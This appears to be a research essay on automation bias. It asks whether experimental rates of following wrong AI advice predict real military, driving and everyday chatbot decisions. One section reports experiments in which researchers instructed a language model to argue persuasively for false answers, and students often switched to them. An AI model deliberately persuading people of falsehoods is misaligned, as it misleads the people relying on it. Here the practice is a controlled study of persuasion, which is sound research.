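In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of this as a case of algorithm aversion. They say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

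According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but was not meant to identify its type, which the crew had to do themselves. One operator picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. So the mistake probably began with a real signal that the operator matched to the wrong aircraft.

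There is better evidence that the crew disregarded correct information about the airliner's altitude. The ship's recordings show the airliner climbing steadily past 12,000 feet, but a crew member repeatedly announced that it was descending. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on without checking his own console display, which showed the true altitude. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" the colleagues who had told him.

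The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. In that sense, the crew relied too little on a machine by relying too much on one another. The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude in real time.

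Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The general in charge of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and not answering warnings. Even with the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony, they couldn't agree whether better use of the machine would have saved the airliner.

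### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reported what unnamed officials said about the Pentagon's investigation, which the Pentagon had not yet published.

The officials described several failures. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from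 ten people to one, and none of its members reviewed the site.

Planners also used Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps manage targets. The officials said some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated information. If so, they made an error of omission, treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. But it isn't clear why they expected Maven to warn them. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

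Former military officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) blamed humans, not AI, because people had supplied the outdated data. That explanation is compatible with over-reliance on AI, since people can enter bad data and then rely on software to catch it. To show that over-reliance caused the strike, investigators would have to show that staff would have checked the site if they hadn't had Maven. Staff might not have checked it even then, because there were so many targets and so few reviewers.

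After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that Maven had not previously done the check some staff expected of it, though it doesn't show how many of them were relying on that check.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

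In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because of a false intelligence report (summarised in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). An analyst had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo, and it wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

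Four unnamed sources gave this account, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One of the sources said the report "almost started a war".

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias, but acknowledges that we don't know exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst may have trusted it too much, or may have checked its answer and missed the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that even before AI, poor analysts failed to question their sources.

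The officials who prepared the operation are a separate case because, according to the summaries, they discovered that AI had helped produce the report only when they examined it closely. Until then, they were trusting what looked like an ordinary report from a colleague. An experiment in which participants know the advice comes from a machine would not reproduce their situation. They also caught the error in time, so the incident shows a successful check as much as a failed one.

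### Why the incidents don't give a rate

In the drone task, researchers knew how often the robot was wrong and how often each participant followed it. Incident records rarely contain either number. Records of the Patriot shootdowns come closest to providing both because the Defense Science Board and Hawley published several totals, but the rate we calculate depends on which total we use.

| What the two shootdowns are divided by | Total | Rate |
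|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US Patriot units | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition aircraft flights | about 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units | millions | about 1 in a million or less |
| Friendly aircraft wrongly presented to operators as threats | unknown | unknown |

The Army regarded the 18% as unacceptable. Because this figure is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, it can't be compared with the reversal rates in the drone experiments. It is also a very imprecise estimate of how often engagements go wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 52%.

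Calculating how often operators followed wrong advice would require the last total in the table. If they had correctly ignored 18 other false threats, the rate would be two out of 20, or 10%, but if there were no others, it would be 100%. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War, so operators probably do avoid some of these mistakes, but nobody seems to have counted the close calls.

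People seldom hear about a bad recommendation that someone rejects. For example, we know roughly how many targets the United States hit on the first day of the Iran war, but not how many outdated entries its reviewers removed from the target list. A famous exception is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report a warning of American missiles that turned out to be false.

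The number of failures is also uncertain because people disagree about the causes. Someone who counts only decisions to accept a machine's advice would include the Tornado and exclude the F/A-18. The Vincennes could count as under-reliance, misplaced trust in colleagues, or a reasonable decision based on bad information. More incidents wouldn't solve this unless investigators classified them all the same way.

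Incidents can still test predictions about what kinds of failure will occur. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned that the Army was heading for trouble with Patriot's automatic mode, based partly on earlier research on automation. An investigator of the 2003 shootdowns said the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is encouraging for the research, but it is only one warning, and we rarely hear about warnings that don't come true. It also doesn't show whether experiments predict how often such failures happen.

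### What shooting simulators show about realism

Researchers have simulated police decisions to shoot for over two decades. Their experiments concern racial bias and contain no AI advice, so they don't measure overtrust in machines. But they are a useful parallel because researchers have compared laypeople with police officers, and simple computer tasks with more realistic simulators.

Correll and colleagues compared police officers with members of the public in *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007). Participants saw pictures of Black and white men holding either a gun or a harmless object, and quickly pressed a button to shoot or not shoot. Both groups showed racial bias in their speed. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to decide against shooting an unarmed man if he was white.

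Members of the public needed less evidence of a gun before shooting when the man was Black, while officers applied the same standard to both races. Officers were also faster and more accurate overall. Members of the public were therefore a reasonable guide to the bias in officers' response times, but a poor guide to whom officers chose to shoot.

More realistic simulators have produced a different result. In *The Reverse Racism Effect* (2016), James and colleagues had 80 patrol officers use modified handguns to respond to life-size videos of suspects. The officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. They also took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, the opposite of what Correll and colleagues found.

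As with the evacuation experiments, realism is only one possible explanation. The videos lasted longer than the pictures and showed more of how a suspect was behaving. Officers may also have worried about the consequences they would face after a real shooting, which would make the simulator more realistic, or about appearing racist to the researchers, which would make it less so. The results don't show which mattered more, but they do show that a simple task may not predict even the direction of an effect in a more detailed one.

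Cesario argues in *What Can Experimental Studies of Bias Tell Us about Real-World Group Disparities?* (2022) that experiments like the button-pressing task can't explain racial disparities in police shootings. They leave out information that officers usually have, such as what a dispatcher has told them and what the suspect has been doing. They also don't account for other influences on the disparities, including differences in how often police encounter each group in dangerous situations. Researchers rarely test whether the conditions that produce bias in the laboratory exist on the street. Cesario concludes that psychologists should abandon using such experiments to explain these disparities.

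Some evidence supports the point about missing information. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac found that the kind of information a dispatcher provides could reduce the effect of race on decisions to shoot.

Some replies published with Cesario's article defended the experiments, arguing that holding everything else constant lets researchers show that race can change a decision, which is hard to establish from records of real encounters. Critics also pointed out that additional information may itself be biased. For example, a dispatcher's description can reflect a caller's prejudice, so an officer who relies on it may still treat people unfairly.

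Both sides have a good point, because an experiment can show that a factor influences decisions in one setting without showing how much it contributes to outcomes elsewhere. The same applies to the drone task. The shooting experiments suggest that giving participants what a real crew has, such as live footage and rules of engagement, could shrink the effect or even reverse it.

Records of police shootings can't easily settle the disagreement, because they omit the encounters in which an officer could have fired but didn't. The apparent racial disparity changes depending on whether researchers compare shootings with the size of each population, the number of arrests or the number of dangerous encounters. The number of dangerous encounters is the most useful of these totals but also the hardest to find, and the Patriot records have the same problem.

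### How researchers validate driving simulators

Driving is the best of the three fields for checking simulations, because researchers can study similar behaviour in a simulator, on a closed track and on public roads. To validate a simulator, they have people drive comparable routes in it and in a real car that records data such as speed, braking and lane position. They then make the same change in both settings and compare its effects.

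In *Driving Simulator Validation for Speed Research* (2002), Godley, Triggs and Fildes had 24 people drive a real car and 20 drive a simulator. Both routes included stretches with rumble strips across the road and similar stretches without them. In both settings, the strips had much the same effect on how drivers slowed down, so the simulator had relative validity for that effect. It did not have absolute validity for speed, because people generally drove faster in the real car.

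Failing to find a difference doesn't establish absolute validity, because a small study might miss a large difference. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate for their purpose, then test whether the true difference is likely to be smaller.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) examined behaviour closer to reliance on automation by comparing how quickly people took back control from it in a simulator and in a Tesla on the road. The times in the two settings were strongly related, which supports relative validity. But the handovers were planned and involved no danger. Researchers can't ethically test on a public road how many drivers would fail to prevent a crash.

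### The Volvo test-track experiment

The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a closed-track experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a partly automated car hit an object. The original study, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), reports three experiments with 106 drivers.

Participants supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about 30 minutes, a vehicle in front of them changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object.

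The researchers had told drivers about the system's limitations and their responsibility to supervise it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but did not prevent these crashes. The drivers who crashed made an error of omission. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

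The experiment used a real moving car that performed reliably for half an hour, so it is more realistic than most simulations of overtrust. But participants knew they were on a test track and, like the students in the staged fire, may have felt safe. A garbage bag also poses little danger, so some people who would hit one on a track might brake for a person on a road. On the other hand, months of smooth driving could make an owner even more trusting than 30 minutes would.

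The "almost 30%" figure is also imprecise. With 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 39%, which accounts for chance but not for the differences between a track and a road.

### What happens on the road

Official investigations have identified crashes like those in the Volvo experiment. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that covered 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency found a dangerous gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

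A later investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which the agency expanded in January 2025, also concerned cars that hit stationary vehicles. So the same kind of failure happens with different manufacturers' systems, on a track and on public roads. But because these investigations began with crashes, they can't show how often drivers successfully intervened.

Let *h* be the number of hazards per million miles that the automation fails to handle, and *f* the share of those that the driver also fails to handle. The number of resulting crashes per million miles is then *h* × *f*. The Volvo experiment estimates *f* under its own conditions. Crash reports provide only the number of crashes, often without the miles driven.

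Suppose a system causes 0.1 such crashes per million miles. If it fails to handle one hazard per million miles, drivers miss 10% of those failures. If it fails to handle ten, they miss only 1%. A low crash rate could therefore come from drivers supervising a very reliable system poorly or an unreliable one very well.

Naturalistic studies can help because they use cameras and sensors in people's cars to record ordinary driving, including the uneventful miles. Morando and colleagues' *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers took back control from Autopilot. Drivers spent less time looking at the road while Autopilot was on than after taking over.

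Experience with automation can make over-reliance worse. Reagan and colleagues studied 20 drivers who used cars with driver assistance for a month (*Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial*, 2021). Those using Volvo's combined steering and speed control were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel.

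These studies broadly support the laboratory results, since people pay less attention when a machine seems to be handling the task. But attention is an imperfect measure of over-reliance. The drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment were looking at the object, so eye tracking would have recorded them as supervising the car properly. Drivers also choose when to use assistance, often on easy stretches of motorway, where looking away may be less dangerous than in town.

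Driving simulators have therefore mostly been useful for predicting the direction, and sometimes the relative size, of effects on measures such as speed and the time people take to resume control. The road data described here does not include a rate comparable to the 28% of drivers who failed to intervene. To calculate one, researchers would have to record both the crashes and the times when the automation missed a hazard but the driver braked in time.

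## Do findings from life-or-death tasks apply to everyday uses of AI?

Holbrook and colleagues chose drone strikes as one example of the grave decisions people make with incomplete information. They also mention picking an investment and judging whether someone is morally to blame. The claim to test is that people who can't tell whether they or a machine is right will often defer to the machine, whatever the decision is about.

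Findings from life-or-death tasks don't cover everything people ask a chatbot. Someone who follows a bad recipe ruins a meal and finds out the same evening. But people also ask about medicines, contracts and pensions, where a mistake can be serious and take months to notice.

### How often people follow a chatbot's wrong answer

The closest everyday counterpart to the drone task is in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

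Participants could use or ignore ChatGPT, which was available beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with access opened it for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it gave the right answer and 31.5% where it gave the wrong one.

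The 79.8% counts only the questions for which people opened the chatbot. Of all the questions where the chatbot would have been wrong, people opened it and followed its answer on about 42% (0.528 × 0.798). On some of the others, they probably made the same tempting mistake unaided, so the share of final answers that matched the wrong advice could be anywhere from 42% to 68.5%. By that broader count, the students in the drone task followed about 66% of wrong advice. The chatbot rate can therefore look higher or lower than the drone rate, depending on the denominator.

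Most of the people who followed a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. On questions the chatbot got wrong, people with access to it were 14.3 points less accurate than people working alone. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, the net loss was about 27 right answers per 100 consultations, although people followed the wrong answer in about 80 of them.

It's also hard to call their behaviour unreasonable. The chatbot was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone. Someone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would therefore have gained a little by always following it. Across both kinds of question, people with the chatbot scored about 51%, five percentage points higher than those without it. But in the drone task, the robot's random opinions lowered accuracy.

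"Surrender" also implies a state of mind that the experiment didn't measure. Shaw and Nave recorded people's answers but not how much thought went into them, so some participants may have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for all but one question, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per question. Those with the time limit followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they saw, and those without it followed 74.6%.

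By contrast, in a Stanford Daily opinion piece, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) writes that the time limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it, and uses this to warn about military targeting. The figure comes from Shaw and Nave's analysis, which found an odds ratio of 3.19, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.03 to 9.88). The ratio also compares people who followed a wrong answer only with people who rejected it and then found the right one.

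| After a wrong answer from the chatbot | Ordinary conditions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | about 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | about 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | about 6% | about 14% |

*These shares come from an analysis that pools all the studies.*

The ratio of the first row to the second tripled mostly because successful rejections became rare. People in a hurry were only slightly more likely to follow the chatbot, but they were much worse at solving the problem once they had rejected its answer. This could still matter in a targeting cell, but it calls for a different remedy, since telling staff to be more sceptical won't give them time to work out the answer.

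The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half learned immediately whether each answer was right, and earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each one that was. They followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers than the control group did.

Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The combination raised participants' accuracy without a chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%. They were now clearly better than the chatbot and more often had the right answer themselves, so they could have rejected more of its advice without becoming more suspicious of AI. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, payment without feedback also reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people still followed far too much of it.

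### What feedback and conversation do

A series of experiments with psychology students separates the effects of feedback from those of payment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students answer 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, even if it was false.

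In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had been especially unsure of. When students got no feedback, the model persuaded them about 89% of the time, whether it had been right or wrong in the first four conversations. When they got feedback after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time, and one that had always been wrong still persuaded them 61% of the time.

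The third experiment was a harder test of the model's influence because the model always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which students had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a one-line message naming the "correct" answer.

| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Conversation | One-line message |
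|---|---|---|
| Feedback, AI right four times before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, AI wrong four times before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, AI right four times before | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, AI wrong four times before | 48% | 16% |

Feedback made students less likely to follow the mistakes of a model with a bad record, but more likely to follow the first mistake of a model with a good one. The second effect may matter more for a commercial chatbot that is usually right. Drone participants received no feedback, so their reversal rate is a poor guide to how people treat a tool they have seen work well.

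Over all conditions, students also switched far more often after a conversation (42% of the time) than after a one-line message (17%). The robot in the drone task gave short verdicts without reasons, so it may have been less persuasive than a chatbot that argues its case. However, the researchers introduced the one-line message as a hint from an "experimental" AI assistant, while students in the conversation groups apparently expected "an advisor", which could account for some of the gap. Ordinary chatbots also aren't instructed to mislead people, so the 42% figure doesn't measure how often people believe their unintentional mistakes.

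In a fourth experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In the aircraft task at West Point, by contrast, people responded about equally to human and AI advice. The language models may have given better arguments than the human advisers, which they couldn't do in a task where the adviser only names an aircraft.

### When a simplified task gives the wrong answer

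Researchers often replace the decision they care about with a proxy task that is easier to measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a common proxy task, predicting an AI's answer, with making the decision oneself.

Participants saw photographs of meals. In the proxy task, 183 people were told how much fat each meal contained and predicted whether the AI would judge it to be above a certain level. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI supported its answers with either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

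In the proxy task, 62% of people preferred the AI that used pictures, and people predicted the AI's answers equally well with either kind of explanation. In the decision task, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with pictures and 48% with lists. There were two possible answers, so they followed the wrong advice 37% and 52% of the time, respectively. The proxy task didn't show this difference, and its preference result was the reverse of the decision task's, so it lacked even relative validity.

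Both tasks were online quizzes, and no participant's diet depended on either. The experiment therefore shows that two laboratory tasks can give different results, but not which one better predicts what people do when they plan meals.

Later research came closer to practice. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues asked professional fraud analysts to review past purchases from an online retailer. An earlier study with the same analysts concluded that explanations of a model's fraud score made them more accurate. In that study, half of the purchases were fraudulent, and approving a fraudulent purchase counted the same as blocking an honest customer.

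Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and weighted each mistake by the money it would cost. They also let analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. Under these conditions, they found no evidence that explanations improved the score. They changed several things at once, so we don't know which change mattered most.

Participants in the drone task made the decision themselves, so it isn't a proxy task in Buçinca's sense, but it has several of the simplifications that Amarasinghe and colleagues removed. Half of the targets were enemies, half of the advice was wrong, and nobody could postpone a decision or refer it to someone else. Most people who ask a chatbot about a house or a rash can postpone the decision and can also ask someone else. According to a survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), researchers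 had not yet established how results from different proxy tasks relate to real applications.

### What people do with answers in daily life

None of these experiments observed people using a chatbot for their own work, health or studies, so they can't show how often people check its answers in those settings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looks at students' maths work on a much larger scale. It links generative AI to less time spent on problems and less lasting knowledge. The pattern varied with age and supervision, and the paper interprets it as cognitive surrender. This is plausible, but students who copy right answers also learn less, so poorer learning doesn't show how often students accept wrong ones.

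Records of edits at work would be similarly hard to interpret, because an employee may change the tone of a chatbot's draft but leave a false figure in it, or check every figure and change nothing. Laboratory measures don't solve this problem either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the experiments that became common around 2020 typically used models that give a single label, which people accept or reject. A chatbot's reply may instead contain ten claims, of which the user believes seven, checks two and overlooks one.

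Over-reliance may be less common than under-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studies how people choose when to delegate to an AI, cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more often across human–AI systems. It also points out that most controlled studies measure only whether people accept a suggestion they have already been shown, which leaves out people who never ask the AI.

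### How the two situations differ

| Feature | Drone task | Typical chatbot use | Evidence that it changes reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the consultation | robot always gives an opinion | user decides | indirect |
| Checking the answer | impossible | often possible, but takes time | indirect |
| Feedback | none | sometimes, often late | strong: Jones and colleagues varied it at random |
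| Amount of use | 12 trials | possibly daily for years | no change over five conversations without feedback |
| Form of the advice | short verdict | explanation and conversation | 42% against 17%, possibly helped by the label |
| Who bears the harm | imaginary civilians | usually the user | no direct test in these experiments |

Whether people choose to consult the AI probably matters because it changes whose behaviour we measure. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who opened the chatbot at least twice trusted AI more than those who used it once or never, who did about as well as people without a chatbot. The drone task gave everyone the robot's advice, including people who would never have asked for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that giving advice only on request might reduce overtrust. That could protect sceptics, but people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot still followed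 about four fifths of its wrong answers.

Reliance on AI should also depend on how much time or money it takes to check an answer, as the model of effort and stakes predicts. Confirming a train time may take ten seconds, while checking legal advice may mean paying a lawyer. Buçinca and colleagues come closest to testing this, because a picture of the wrong food is easy to recognise as a mistake, but they varied the type of explanation, not the time or money needed to verify an answer.

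The effect of the amount of use is harder to assess. Jones and colleagues found that students' trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. They had expected students to start out wary and to gain trust in a good model. Five conversations in one session can't show what happens over years, when a user may discover some errors and forget to look for others.

The Swiss survey by Michel and Siegrist provides only limited evidence on whether it matters who bears the harm. Respondents' average preferred level of AI involvement was 40 out of 100 for investing a pension and 33 for making a medical diagnosis. If they act on these preferences, they will consult AI less often when their own money or health is at risk, but they may follow its advice just as readily once they have asked for it.

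### Which patterns recur, and which rates don't transfer

People defer more to AI when they are unsure, both in the drone task and in conversations with a chatbot, and some of this deference is sensible. In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, each ten points of initial confidence reduced the odds of persuasion by about a quarter.

People can also filter out some bad advice, but this seems to depend on what they already know. In their first conversation with the model, about a question they felt sure of, the students in Jones and colleagues' study accepted 84% of true arguments against their answer and 57% of false ones. On the questions they were least sure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. The people most inclined to ask for help may therefore be the least able to recognise bad advice.

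People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, just as drone participants who rated the robot as highly intelligent were more likely to follow it. Shaw and Nave also asked about trust only after the task, so it is again unclear whether trust led people to follow the AI or following it increased their trust.

The percentages apply much less well to everyday uses. Jones and colleagues drew all their questions from the same set of 30 and recruited students from the same pool for their first three experiments, yet the share who changed their answer on the last question ranged from 6% to 95%, depending on how sure the students were, whether they received feedback, the model's record and whether it could argue. A home buyer may be as unsure as a drone participant, but can spend weeks on the decision and pay a surveyor to inspect the house. Neither the drone task's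 58.3% nor the chatbot's 79.8% is an estimate of how many buyers would follow bad advice.

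## How can a study support a stronger inference from simulation to practice?

A rate from one task can help predict behaviour in another if researchers know how the two settings differ and have measured how those differences affect behaviour. Researchers can adjust the rate arithmetically for some differences, such as a different mix of cases. For others, such as whether the stakes are real, they need experiments that directly test whether the result transfers.

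### Correcting for the mix of cases

In an invented example, laboratory participants follow 18% of a machine's wrong advice when they can check the answer and 62% when they can't. Half the cases are of each kind, so the overall rate is 40%. A company whose staff can check 80% of cases should expect a rate of 26.8% (0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 62%).

Statisticians call this reweighting. For any number of case types, the expected field rate is

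*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …,

where each *w* is the share of field cases that belong to one type, and each *r* is the laboratory rate for that type. The calculation assumes that people follow wrong advice at the same rate within each type in both places. If the pressure of real work raised both rates by ten percentage points, the true figure would be 36.8%, and nothing in the laboratory data would reveal the mistake.

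The shares also have to describe the cases in which the machine is wrong, which may differ from its cases overall. Suppose the machine errs in 1% of the cases that staff can check and 4% of those they can't. If staff can check 800 of 1,000 cases, the machine would give wrong advice in eight cases of each kind, and the expected rate would return to 40%.

Reweighting can't correct for a type of case that the experiment left out. If a tenth of the wrong advice in practice concerned such cases, and the over-reliance rate for the rest was 26.8%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 34%.

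### Correcting for how often the machine is wrong

In a second invented example, people make 1,000 decisions between two options. They are right 70% of the time alone, and they follow 60% of the machine's advice that contradicts them, whether it is right or wrong. A machine-induced error occurs when someone would have been right alone but follows wrong advice. The expected number of these errors is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 210 if the machine is wrong half the time, and 8.4 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

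These totals are based on the assumption that people are no more likely to be wrong on the cases the machine gets wrong than on the cases it gets right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same assumption in its formula for final accuracy, which adds up the cases where both are right, those where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and those where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice.

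| In 1,000 decisions | Machine wrong 50% of the time | Machine wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost to wrong advice | 210 | 8.4 |
| Wrong answers corrected by right advice | 90 | 176.4 |
| Final accuracy (70% without the machine) | 58% | 87% |

The same willingness to switch lowers people's accuracy by 12 points with the less reliable machine and raises it by about 17 with the more reliable one. Switching has no net effect when the machine is right 70% of the time, as often as they are. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work indicating that automation may be worse than none when its reliability is below 70% to 75%. The robot in the drone task was well below this range, so the accuracy its partners lost is a poor guide to how much a useful machine would help or harm.

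The number of decisions matters too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency where better screening halves the error rate, but AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so the agency approves 50% more harmful ones.

### Why people may follow more wrong advice when errors are rare

The figure of 8.4 assumes that people still follow 60% of wrong advice when wrong advice is rare. They may follow more, because checking becomes less worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a final answer as wrong only if the machine errs and the person misses the error. Suppose that a wrong final answer costs £10 and that checking catches 80% of the machine's errors. A check is then worth £4 on average if the machine is wrong half the time, but only 16 pence if it is wrong 2% of the time.

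If the effort of each check is worth 50 pence, a sensible person will stop checking the better machine. To keep that person checking, an employer who relied on a bonus for each error caught would have to offer at least £1.25 per error with the worse machine and £31.25 with the better one. The paper cites Bastani and Cachon (2025), who showed that under some payment schemes the cost of keeping people attentive can grow rapidly as AI improves.

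Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides experimental evidence that people respond this way. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to judge applicants only on mathematical ability, which a survey had already measured, so there were right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations, and recruiters knew what kind of AI they had. Those with a better AI put in less effort, accepted its choices more automatically and judged applicants less accurately. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

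The 1,000-decision example wouldn't have predicted that loss of accuracy, because it keeps people's own accuracy at 70%. With that accuracy fixed, people who followed all the wrong advice from a machine that erred 2% of the time would make only 14 machine-induced errors. A recruiter who stops reading applications carefully may no longer be 70% accurate.

Even motivated people overlook rare things. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people searching images miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. This happens to trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. Someone looking for an AI's rare mistakes may have the same difficulty.

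Monitoring also seems to get worse with practice. In a dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) had people fly a simulated aircraft while watching an automated display for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which kept declining as they gained experience with highly reliable systems. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, this kind of complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. An experiment that gives people only one task could therefore miss it.

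Seeing an aid fail can make people more careful. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail, nine (20%) followed its first wrong diagnosis. The other 44 had seen it fail at the start of the session, and two of them (5%) followed a later wrong diagnosis.

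The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one made no significant difference. Among students who hadn't seen a failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. These results don't support the idea that over-reliance grows steadily with each success, but the session lasted about two hours at most, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years at work.

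It is also unclear how long the benefit of seeing a failure lasts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had included an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, and those 11 tasks came from just six people. Manzey's students, by contrast, kept checking carefully through 20 correct diagnoses, perhaps because they had learned in training exactly what to check.

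Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people to machines that err in 50%, 10% or 2% of cases, and reporting results for the first error separately from later ones. They should also match the kinds of error, because two aids with the same error rate can lead people to make different mistakes. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid in a simulated drone task. Participants complied with its warnings more often if it tended to miss hazards than if it tended to give false alarms, but they relied on it less when it gave no warning.

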